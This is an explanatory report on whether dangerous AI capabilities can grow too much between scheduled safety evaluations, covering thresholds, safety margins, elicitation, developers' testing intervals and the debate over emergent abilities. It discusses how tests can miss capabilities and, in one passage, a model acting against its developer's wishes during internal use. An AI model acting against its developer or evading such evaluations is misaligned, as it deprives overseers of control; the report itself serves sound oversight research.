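# Whether dangerous AI capabilities can jump between assessments

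## What counts as a jump between two assessments

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons, breaking into computer networks or automating AI research. They space these tests by the amount of computation used in training, by the calendar or by the release of new models. This schedule protects people only if a model cannot gain too much ability between tests. People disagree about whether it can, and those on both sides often mean different things by a jump.

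The same test results can look like a jump or a smaller improvement, depending on what the tester records. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the American developer Anthropic, completed 16 steps on average, and no model had ever finished the attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show whether the model could break into a well-guarded company. A tester who recorded only whether the attack succeeded would still have seen a change from failure to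 success, while one who counted steps would have seen the average rise from 16 to 22.

### Thresholds, margins and the other terms

These tests help decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. A developer's policy or a law sets the level of dangerous capability at which those safeguards become compulsory, called the capability threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, which itself evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies. OpenAI's policy has two for each kind of danger. A model that reaches "High" must have robust safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must have them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. The thresholds usually describe what a person could do with the model, such as whether a novice could create a known biological threat, so testers have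 to translate them into tasks they can score.

An assessment point is a moment when someone tests a model against these thresholds. The assessment interval is the compute, time or development work that a policy allows between two of these points.

A test's result depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and repeated attempts that testers use to bring out what a model can do. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may look incapable until somebody finds a prompt that gets round the refusal. Mythos Preview was still making progress in AISI's network simulation when it reached the institute's limit of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). OpenAI's policy therefore treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do in the world.

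Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers also use a measure called effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the operations, a model trained with it has twice the effective compute of one trained with the old method and the same number of operations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model trained sixteen months after another with the same number of operations has four times the effective compute.

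The safety margin is the distance between the level that prompts action and the level that would be dangerous. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, created a margin by setting tests to trigger somewhat below the levels that worried the company, because a training run can overshoot the point where the developer meant to stop. (Anthropic has since revised the policy many times; its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.4.) The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for a margin. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, providers must account for gaps in their own evaluations when they quantify it.

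A jump is a gain between two adjacent assessment points that is much larger than the earlier trend predicted, so identifying one requires a forecast. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a search through the history of technology for breaks in trend, shows how to measure one. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A new invention now takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so AI Impacts counts it as a discontinuity of 95 years. A tester could do the same calculation with assessment intervals in place of years.

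Calculating the size of a discontinuity is easier than choosing the trend to measure it against. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 shows eleven discontinuities of ten to a hundred years if the trend is assumed to be linear or exponential, but none above ten years if it is assumed to be hyperbolic. The choice of quantity can matter as much. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per weight of explosive some seven thousand years ahead of its trend, yet AI Impacts found no clear sign that they made explosives more cost-effective. The phrase "much larger" also needs a numerical threshold. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes a 2007 rise in computer chess performance, worth a bit over five years of earlier progress, as a discontinuity, while the historical investigation noted only those above ten years.

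### The choice of axis

Capability growth can be plotted against at least five variables: training compute, research effort, calendar time, successive models, or steps within one training run. The same growth can be smooth against one variable and abrupt against another.

Suppose an ability rises by ten points with every tenfold increase in compute. If a developer multiplies its compute by ten every two years, the ability will follow a straight line whether it is plotted against the logarithm of compute or against time. If the developer then rents a very large cluster and multiplies its compute by a hundred in six months, the line against compute keeps the same slope, while the line against time becomes much steeper. A new training method may instead bring a large gain for very little extra compute. That gain looks abrupt when plotted against compute, although hundreds of people may have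 worked on the method for a year and the gain per hour of their work was ordinary.

Shah and colleagues build this distinction into their safety strategy. They assume that general capabilities grow without large jumps relative to compute, research effort and data. They don't assume this for calendar time, because AI systems may come to do much of the research on AI. Research effort could then increase sharply within months, and progress with it, but they expect the gain per unit of effort to stay roughly on trend. They would count a sufficiently drastic acceleration relative to the inputs as a jump.

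Successive models are a poor unit for measuring jumps because the developer decides which models to build and name. If it skips an intermediate size, two ordinary gains appear as one. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a saved state of a model) of Mythos Preview solved "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. The earlier checkpoint had not completed "Cooling Tower". Comparing checkpoints therefore shows another change from failure to success, which comparing only named models would miss. Comparing steps within a single training run gives the finest measure. If a developer tests only the finished model, all the gains made during that run appear as one.

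Two of these axes matter to a tester. The first is the one the testing rule uses. Anthropic described its 2023 approach as testing "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve", while other rules count months. A rule based on compute works well when capabilities grow quickly over time, as long as compute grows equally fast, but it doesn't help with a gain that requires hardly any extra compute. The second is always calendar time, because people need weeks or months to build safeguards, however smoothly capabilities grow with compute.

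### Four meanings of "discontinuous"

In mathematics, a function is discontinuous at a point if its value jumps there no matter how small the change in its input. No series of tests could show that a capability behaves this way, because you can draw either a smooth curve or a broken one through any finite set of results. Shah and colleagues note that a smooth process can look discontinuous when five data points have to span many orders of magnitude of compute. So when people in this debate speak of a discontinuity, they rarely mean the mathematical kind, and if they do, they could not have observed it.

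Progress can be fast and still continuous. The essay *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) gives the example of generative adversarial networks, an older technique for producing images. In 2014 they made poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 the faces were nearly photographic. Each paper improved a little on the one before and used somewhat more compute, and no single project leapt ahead. The essay calls such growth continuous because it matches what one would have extrapolated. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* describes a general shift in the debate from "fast or slow" to "continuous or discontinuous". In these terms, even a quick transition between two stages of AI can be continuous. This is a sensible way to talk about history, but it can mislead a tester, because someone who had looked at those face generators only in 2014 and 2018 would have seen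 one enormous gain.

The rate of progress sometimes changes without a jump. Land speed records rose by about 1.8 miles per hour a year until shortly after the first jet-propelled car, and then by 164 miles per hour a year. AI Impacts found no discontinuity equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate when it measured the records against a single straight line, but it found four, of 12 to 25 years, when it treated the series as several lines. After the rate increases, the first large gain looks like a one-off surprise, but every later assessment interval will also be too long if it was chosen using the old rate.

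Finally, people call a gain discontinuous when they mean that nobody predicted it. This describes the forecasters, who may have fitted the wrong curve or had no test for the ability. A smooth rise can surprise everyone who was not measuring it. A huge gain can also be expected, for example by a developer about to train with a hundred times its previous compute. Defining a jump as a gain far above trend comes closest to this last meaning, but requires someone to have written down the trend beforehand.

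### Gain per interval and the safety margin

A tester can leave most of this unresolved, because the safety margin only has to cover the total growth in ability between assessments, whatever the shape of the curve. If *T* is the capability threshold and *M* is the safety margin, action begins at *T* − *M*. In the worst case, an assessment finds a model just below *T* − *M*, so nobody acts. Ability then grows by an amount *G* before the next assessment, so the new model is just below *T* − *M* + *G*. If *G* is no larger than *M*, the model is still short of the threshold when the test triggers action. If *G* is larger, the model can already be past the threshold by up to *G* − *M*.

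Suppose the threshold on some scale is 60, the margin is 10, and an assessment puts a model at 49. If the trend predicts a gain of 3 and the next model gains 8, that is a jump on most definitions. It does no harm, because the new model is at 57 and the developer still has room to act. If the trend instead predicts a gain of 12 and the next model gains exactly 12, there is no jump, but the model is at 61, past the threshold. Steady growth can therefore exceed a margin just as a jump can, but a tester who forecast the growth could have shortened the interval between assessments in advance. Jumps are dangerous because nobody set the interval or the margin to allow for them.

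Weak elicitation uses up the same margin. If the testers miss 4 points of what the model can do, the model that scored 49 was really at 53, and the gain of 8 that was harmless before now takes it to 61. The condition for safety becomes *G* + *E* ≤ *M*, where *E* is the number of points the testers missed.

Shah and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without the algebra. The less predictable the gains, the wider the safety margins must be, until adequate protection becomes too expensive. They would tolerate sudden gains that are rare, stay within a narrow skill, and do not take a model from complete inability to reliable performance in one go. The last condition rests on the idea that severe harm requires someone to carry out a complex plan reliably, so a model that succeeds only occasionally is more a warning than a catastrophe. That seems right for plans that allow only one attempt, but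 much less convincing when an attacker can easily try again.

### Late detection and overshoot

An assessment can find a threshold crossing late, or find it on time when the model is already far past the threshold, and these problems need different fixes. Suppose a model is at 61 in January, past the threshold of 60, but the testers prompt it badly and score it at 48. In July a better-equipped team tests the same model and gets 61. The developer has found the crossing six months late, although the model is only one point past the threshold. Suppose instead that the January model really was at 49, and that its successor scores 74 when tested on the day it finishes training. That test came as early as the schedule allowed, but the model overshot the threshold by 14 points.

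Earlier tests and better elicitation reduce delay. A developer needs shorter intervals or a wider margin to guard against overshoot, because a more skilful test on the same day would only have confirmed the 74. The safeguards the developer has prepared may also be too weak after an overshoot, because it designed them for a model near the threshold. Under OpenAI's two-level policy, a model that went from below "High" to "Critical" in one interval would have needed the strictest safeguards during a period of development that was already over.

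How much harm either failure can do depends on who has access to the model before the test. Many developers test a model before releasing it to the public, which limits what outside users can do with an unmeasured capability. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that if employees are already using the model when it is tested, the test cannot prevent them from misusing it or stop the model from acting against its developer's wishes inside the company. METR therefore asks for tests before widespread internal use at the latest. California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, partly addresses this by requiring large developers to describe how they review their assessments when they decide to use a model extensively in-house. Theft is harder to prevent by changing when tests take place. Once training has produced the weights, the numbers that make up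 the model, somebody can steal them for as long as the company keeps them, even if it withdraws the model from the public or stops its own staff from using it.

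## How fixed assessment intervals are set

A developer that uses a fixed interval promises to test again after a set increase in training compute or a set number of months. To choose the interval, it has to predict how much ability its models will gain before the next test. This prediction is simple if ability grows smoothly.

### The rule for smooth growth

The developer first tests its current model with strong elicitation. It then estimates how many points scores rise per year by comparing models from the past few years, and how many they rise per doubling of compute by training models of several sizes. Finally, it sets the safety margin and picks the longest interval in which the expected gain stays within that margin.

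Let *g* be the growth rate, *M* the margin and *T* the length of the interval (earlier, *T* stood for the threshold). Steady growth brings a gain of *g* × *T* between two tests, so the earlier condition for safety becomes:

*g* × *T* ≤ *M*

The longest safe interval is the margin, *M*, divided by the growth rate, *g*. With a margin of 10 points and growth of 12 points a year, the developer must test again within ten months.

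The condition looks slightly different for compute, where the usual assumption is that each doubling brings the same gain. Let *F* be the multiple of effective compute that the developer allows itself between tests. The number of doublings in *F* is log2(*F*), so a fourfold increase contains two doublings and an eightfold increase three. If *g* now stands for the gain per doubling, the condition becomes:

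*g* × log2(*F*) ≤ *M*

If the margin is the same 10 points and each doubling of compute adds 4 points, the developer can allow two and a half doublings between assessments, or about 5.7 times the compute.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are behind the most capable ones, combines a capability forecast with a fixed evaluation schedule. To make the forecast, the developer fits scaling laws, which relate performance to training compute, to its results on dangerous-capability tests. Before each larger training run, it writes an argument for how much further it can scale without passing a threshold for which it has no safeguards. An outside organisation must approve the argument, and the developer must stop if it reaches the approved limit. The schedule requires a full evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at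 least every six months.

The formula would allow any interval shorter than the maximum, and a very short one would need hardly any margin, but testing takes time. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's account of practice among AI developers, automated question sets run quickly but often give an incomplete picture, while studies that compare people working with and without a model take longer and provide better evidence about real harm.

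### The rules of 2023 and 2024

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months. The company said it tests at intervals because it trains models in discrete sizes, testing a half-trained model takes effort, and a serious test probably requires fine-tuning the model first. The fixed interval was meant to limit how far a model could overshoot before anyone noticed.

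Anthropic aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute, meaning that its tests should trigger when a model had about a sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous one. A model that falls just short of triggering a test may have almost four times as much effective compute by the next assessment, which still leaves a factor of 1.5 before the dangerous level. Anthropic wanted this spare room so that training could continue while the tests ran. That explains why the margin had to be larger than the interval between assessments, but not why the interval was fourfold rather than threefold or fivefold. Anthropic suggested that higher levels of risk might call for testing at every twofold increase.

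The policy also covered the case where the interval turned out to be too long. If a model had already passed the next threshold during training, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to its weights and consider deleting them. It would then revise the policy, for example by testing more often.

Because Anthropic measured both the interval and the margin in compute, it could compare them without knowing how much a doubling of compute raises test scores. Designing the tests does require that estimate, because the designer must know how a model with a sixth of the dangerous amount of compute would score. In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin, saying that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the precise margin needed. Instead, it asked its teams to make a positive case that a model was far enough below the thresholds, with informal estimates of what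 further scaling would add.

The calendar limit covered improvements that compute doesn't measure well, such as better fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic explained in a later version of the policy, quoted by METR, that it counted months because it had no metric for the effect of these improvements. The 2024 revision kept the fourfold rule but lengthened the calendar limit from three months to six. Anthropic had found that the shorter limit led its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive tests and better methods.

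OpenAI chose a shorter compute interval, planning to test at least every time effective training compute doubled, after fine-tuning the model to bring out dangerous capabilities, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) describes forecasting as a way to gain lead time for safety and security measures, which is a reason to test often but doesn't explain the choice of a factor of two. OpenAI also worried about AI systems that could do AI research on their own, and gave the example of a model that finds and validates a twofold improvement in compute efficiency. Such an improvement would double effective compute, enough to trigger a new round of tests, without any new hardware.

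Google DeepMind's 2024 *Frontier Safety Framework* had the longest compute interval of the three companies. It set a test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Naver, a South Korean internet company, adopted similar numbers. METR quotes Naver's goal of evaluating quarterly, or sooner if performance increased sixfold. Naver looked at compute because larger systems usually perform better, so compute can indicate capability.

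Converting the three compute rules into months makes them easier to compare. In a footnote to its 2026 policy, Anthropic describes a hypothetical year in which developers use three times as much compute and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. If progress then doubled in speed, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year.

| Rule | Doublings between tests | Months between tests at ninefold growth a year | Months between tests at 81-fold growth a year |
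|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI 2023, twofold | 1 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Anthropic 2023 and 2024, fourfold | 2 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| Google DeepMind 2024, sixfold | 2.6 | 9.8 | 4.9 |

If compute grew ninefold a year, Anthropic's 2024 limit of six months would have come before its limit of a fourfold increase in compute. At 81-fold growth a year, the compute limit would have come first, after less than four months. Using both limits made sense because the compute limit shortens the interval when scaling speeds up, and the calendar limit ensures a test even when a developer improves a model with little additional compute.

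### The intervals in force in 2026

Anthropic no longer uses a compute interval. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since 8 July 2026, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report presents the evidence about dangerous capabilities, the safeguards in place and the company's reasons for continuing development and deployment. This interval applies to publication and doesn't set how often staff must run each test. A report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If the next report follows six months later, readers will by then be relying on information about seven months old. Separate analyses of individual models partly fill the gap. The policy requires one when a model is significantly more capable or more dangerous than those Anthropic has already analysed.

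OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties assessments to deployments. In the passages that METR quotes, the framework covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, agents that substantially advance the capability frontier (including significant ones that only OpenAI's staff use), and smaller updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives advances in reasoning as a reason for testing more often, because they allow the company to improve models more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) said the company would revise the framework again but didn't announce a fixed interval.

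Some other companies still required assessments at fixed intervals when METR compiled their policies in December 2025. Microsoft checked its models at least every six months for gains from fine-tuning and tools, and Naver aimed to assess its models every quarter. Google DeepMind had switched to assessing a model before its first external deployment and again when a later version had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better.

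Regulation now also sets fixed intervals. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers must update the risk documentation for their most capable models on the market at least every six months. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they specify another reasonable schedule. Both intervals are for reporting, as Anthropic's is. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no fixed interval, but OpenAI is subject to both of these, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how it intends to comply.

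### An example with six months and three

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score of general capability. Anthropic computes its own version, whose values are not directly comparable with Epoch's. If Anthropic's models gained 13.6 points a year on that version at a steady rate, they would gain 6.8 points in six months and 3.4 in three. Halving the interval between assessments would therefore halve the margin needed to cover growth before the next one.

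The same figures can be used to calculate the interval from the margin. A developer that can allow a margin of only 5 points has to test about every 4.4 months. If testing takes a month and development continues meanwhile, the models gain another 1.1 points before anyone has the result, so a six-month interval needs a margin of about 7.9 points.

The same calculation applies to Anthropic's 2024 decision to lengthen its calendar limit from three months to six. At this rate, shortening the interval from six months to three saves 3.4 points of margin. But weak elicitation also uses up margin, so if hurried tests miss 4 points more than thorough ones, the shorter interval leaves less margin overall. Anthropic gave no figures with its explanation, so it is hard to say whether three months was too short. A developer can avoid part of this trade-off by running quick automated tests often and thorough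 ones less often. Anthropic's 2024 policy worked roughly this way, using a preliminary assessment to decide whether a model needed a comprehensive one. The EU code likewise provides for lighter evaluations between full assessments.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula works only if growth in the next interval resembles the growth used to estimate *g*. Growth would not stay similar if AI progress became twice as fast, plausibly because AI systems were doing much of the work. Anthropic's current policy counts this as one way for its models to cross the threshold for automated research. At 27.2 points a year instead of 13.6, six months would bring 13.6 points, twice the margin the developer had prepared. A sudden jump would cause a similar shortfall even if the average rate stayed the same, so it needs its own allowance.

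The score also has to track the dangerous capability. A general index averages over many skills, and OpenAI warned in 2023 that capabilities in different domains may improve at different rates. If a model's skill at cyberattacks grew twice as fast as its ECI score, on a comparable scale, a margin based on the index would be half the size it should be. For the same reason, OpenAI's 2023 commitments took effect when any one category of risk increased.

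A compute rule requires the developer to measure effective compute. In 2023, Anthropic proposed doing this by tracking capabilities, for instance through a model's average error in predicting text. A new training method might make a model much better at solving problems while barely changing that error, and the model would then reach the fourfold limit too late. Anthropic also noted that performance may not rise linearly with compute partway through a training run, so a mid-training test can poorly predict the finished model's performance.

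Finally, the formula covers growth only up to the test that triggers action. If a developer keeps improving its models while it builds safeguards, the margin has to cover that period too. At 13.6 points a year, nine months of building would add 10.2 points to the 6.8 already needed for a six-month interval. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if the necessary safeguards weren't ready when a test triggered action, but since February 2026 its commitments to delay development have depended partly on what its competitors are doing.

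## Emergent abilities and the objection that the metric creates them

To set an interval between assessments, a developer has to measure how fast an ability is growing. If every small model scores zero on a task, the estimated gain per doubling of compute is also zero, and the formula would allow an interval of any length. In 2022, researchers, most of them at Google, reported dozens of abilities that seemed to follow this pattern. A year later, three researchers at Stanford argued that much of the suddenness came from how the tasks were scored, and that the models had been improving steadily.

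### The claim of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper argues that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a graph of performance against training compute, the line stays at the level of random guessing up to some scale and then climbs well above it.

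Many of their examples come from few-shot prompting, in which the tester shows the model a few solved examples before the question, without further training. OpenAI's GPT-3 models, released in 2020, scored close to zero at adding and subtracting three-digit numbers until training compute reached 2.3 × 10²² operations. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than chance, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, GPT-3 was still at chance with about 3 × 10²³ operations, and its developers suspected that its architecture was to blame. Google's PaLM beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ without the architectural changes they had suggested. Anyone who had concluded from GPT-3's results that this kind of model couldn't do the task would have been proved wrong after an eightfold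 increase in compute, which is less than two of the fourfold intervals in Anthropic's early policies.

The largest group of examples comes from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" classifies 210 of these tasks, which two of its authors sorted by hand. It lists 67 as emergent and 58 as improving smoothly. On dozens of others, no model beat chance.

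Wei and colleagues recognized that the amount of compute at which an ability appears can vary between models. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters (weights) beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where the largest GPT-3 model had failed, although it used slightly less compute. They thought better training data or differences in architecture might explain this. A developer therefore can't treat the compute at which somebody else's model acquired an ability as a safe limit for its own.

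Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) note in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that some studies use "emergent" more loosely, for any ability that a model was not explicitly trained for, such as analogical reasoning. Such an ability can grow as gradually as any other.

### How scoring can produce a jump

Wei and colleagues warned that a test which accepts only an exact answer could hide gradual improvement. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this warning into a mathematical model. It starts from the loss, which measures how little probability a model gave to the correct next token. For a single token, the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. Researchers have found that average loss falls smoothly as models grow, so the model assumes, for illustration, that

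loss = (*N* / *c*)^*α*

where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a positive constant and *α* is a negative one. The probability *p* of getting a token right is then exp(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1 as *N* grows.

Now suppose a tester gives credit only when all *L* tokens of an answer are right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the probability of a correct answer is the product of *L* equal probabilities:

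exact match ≈ *p*^*L*

The tester could instead count the wrong tokens. Their expected number is about *L* × (1 − *p*), which changes linearly with *p*. For a ten-token answer, the two methods give very different results for the same models.

| Probability that each token is right | Share of answers entirely right | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
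| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The improvement from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three of the five errors but raises the share of correct answers only to 11%. Improving further to 0.99 removes fewer errors but raises that share to 90%.

Multiple-choice questions produce a jump in a different way, because the usual score depends only on which option the model gives the highest probability. On a question with two options, the score goes from 0 to 1 when the probability of the right option rises from 0.49 to 0.51.

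The formula *p*^*L* gives only a rough forecast. It assumes that token errors are independent, which Schaeffer and his co-authors say is false, and the resulting error can be large. Suppose a model gets every token right on half the questions and 80% of tokens right on the other half. Its average *p* is 0.90, but it answers about 55% of ten-token questions correctly, while the formula gives 35%.

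Scoring is only part of their explanation. A small test set can make a low success rate look like zero, and a model family may have few large models. The shortage of large models matters a great deal for assessment intervals. Gopher, a DeepMind family that Wei and colleagues used for MMLU, had one model trained with about 1.3 × 10²² operations and a next larger model trained with about 5.5 × 10²³, a 43-fold increase. A developer testing at every fourfold increase in training compute would have had two more assessments in between, and might have seen the ability grow.

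### Three tests of the objection

The Stanford researchers first rescored arithmetic by GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT. They asked four models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they required exact answers of four or five digits, performance seemed to jump. They then counted how many tokens they would have to add, delete or replace in the same outputs to correct each one. On that measure, the models improved steadily with size. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance on exact answers, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as *p*^*L* predicts.

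The outputs stayed the same, so only the scoring can explain the difference between the curves. But counting edits is an odd way to judge arithmetic. If each digit is a token, 9,245 is one edit away from 1,245, even though it is off by 8,000. The smooth curve shows that larger models got more digits right, which is weaker evidence that they were gradually learning to add.

For the second test, Schaeffer and colleagues surveyed the scoring methods in BIG-Bench. They reasoned that if the abilities really appeared suddenly, the jumps should show up under every sensible metric. They applied a numerical test for sudden gains and found possible emergence under at most 5 of 39 metrics. In Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, multiple-choice grading and exact string match accounted for more than 92% of the cases. The team also rescored LaMDA, a Google model family whose outputs were available,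 and the jumps seen under multiple-choice grading disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options.

The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If most do, most emergent abilities will appear under them whatever the cause. The LaMDA comparison doesn't have this problem because it keeps the tasks fixed.

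Wei and colleagues also tried several metrics that give partial credit for matching words, on three BIG-Bench tasks that require a written answer, and still saw jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that two popular metrics of this kind, BLEU and a version of ROUGE, are themselves abrupt. BLEU combines the matches for sequences of one, two, three and four words, and a zero for any length makes the whole score zero. A perfect three-word answer therefore scores zero, since it contains no four-word sequence.

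The third test instead created jumps where nobody had reported any. The researchers trained image networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, an ability seemed to appear suddenly. They got a similar result by requiring a network to classify several handwritten characters correctly in a row. This shows that a metric can create a jump by itself, but not that one did so in any particular language task.

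The tests are good evidence that some other quantity often improves smoothly before the score people watch begins to move. Wei and colleagues had found this themselves on six BIG-Bench tasks, where LaMDA's loss on the correct answers fell with scale even while its scores stayed close to chance. On the three tasks with written answers, however, the loss also began to fall faster at about the scale where the scores rose sharply, so the scoring may not have created the whole effect.

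Schaeffer and colleagues said that language models may still have emergent abilities, and that only some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. An article by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, went further, discussing the work under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". Foreseeing it would require picking the right precursor in advance, but in the Stanford tests the researchers looked for smooth measures on tasks where they already knew that a jump had appeared.

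Shah and colleagues call this a possible hindsight bias, in which people see a jump on the natural metric and then search for a linear one that removes it. The criticism is fair for edit distance on arithmetic, but less so for measures based on probability, because loss and the Brier score were standard long before this debate. A developer could decide today to record them for every dangerous-capability test, but would still need to know what value to worry about. Wei and colleagues had the loss curves and could not use them to say at what scale the abilities would appear.

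### Transitions that remain under continuous metrics

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied by training more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted the models' scores on 12 datasets against pre-training loss, which is a model's average error in predicting that text. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

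Scores on eight of the datasets improved from the start. On the other four (two exams and two sets of mathematical word problems), the models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for the exams with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and concluded that the turning point remained.

The Brier score did improve before that point, but the models may not have been learning the subject. On questions with four options, a model that gives each option a probability of 0.25 gets a Brier score of 0.75 (lower is better). A model that is always certain but right only a quarter of the time averages 1.5. As it becomes less certain, its score can fall from 1.5 to 0.75 without any gain in knowledge. Du and colleagues' models scored no better than 0.75 before the turning point. Some of the smooth improvement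 that Schaeffer and colleagues saw in LaMDA could have had the same cause, so testers who use the Brier score should always compare it with the score for uniform guessing.

Performance climbed gradually once the loss had fallen below 2.2, so a developer might still fit several tests into the climb. But the developer could not have predicted the rate of the climb from tests run before it began. Nor is 2.2 a useful threshold for other models, since loss depends on the training text and on how a developer divides it into tokens. Du and colleagues add that nothing guarantees further turning points at larger scales.

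*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports a different kind of evidence that scoring is not the whole explanation. It compares models trained to add numbers in runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training. Under exact match, the models fall into two groups, one that does well on longer sums and one that does badly. To check whether exact match had created the split, the researchers averaged the loss on each answer's worst token across all answers. The two groups remained under this measure, which is continuous and doesn't multiply probabilities together as *p*^*L* does.

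*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases, but that researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and inside models during single training runs. It leaves open which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. This seems the best reading of the evidence so far. However, a sharp transition within one training run doesn't show that successive finished models will differ sharply, and many reported cases of emergence come from comparing finished models.

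### From a smooth loss to a test score

Even when a smooth precursor exists, a developer has to convert it into the score that its policy uses. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines why this is so difficult. Schaeffer, who also led the 2023 objection, and colleagues studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They followed each question through the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a mark, and checked at each step how closely the result tracked training compute.

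The researchers began with the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could have written. On one science benchmark, this measure had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they kept only the listed options and rescaled the probabilities to add up to one, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Converting the probabilities into right or wrong answers weakened the relationship further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

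Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they also depend on how a model divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. Even a perfect forecast of the correct answer's probability would therefore not be enough to predict whether the model answers correctly.

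These fluctuations don't cancel out over a large test, because a shift in probability between wrong options changes the mark only when one of them is close to overtaking the right answer. The Brier score doesn't solve the problem, since it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. In 2023 the Stanford group had suggested that continuous metrics were probably better for forecasting, but the later work shows that a continuous metric can still track compute poorly on individual questions.

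Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and their co-authors suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together with compute, which may help with forecasting. But for any given probability of the right option, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They left open whether the method would work. Their models were small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and multiple-choice questions are among the simplest tests developers use. Shah and colleagues point out that many tasks, such as writing code that passes a set of checks, have no obvious smooth alternative to the pass rate.

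### The metric that matters for harm

Shah and colleagues argue in their discussion of general capabilities that people often care about the nonlinear metric itself. The same is true of many dangerous tasks. For example, a program that breaks into a network may be useless if one essential part fails. For tasks like these, the steep rise in *p*^*L* is a steep rise in danger, even though the underlying improvement is smooth.

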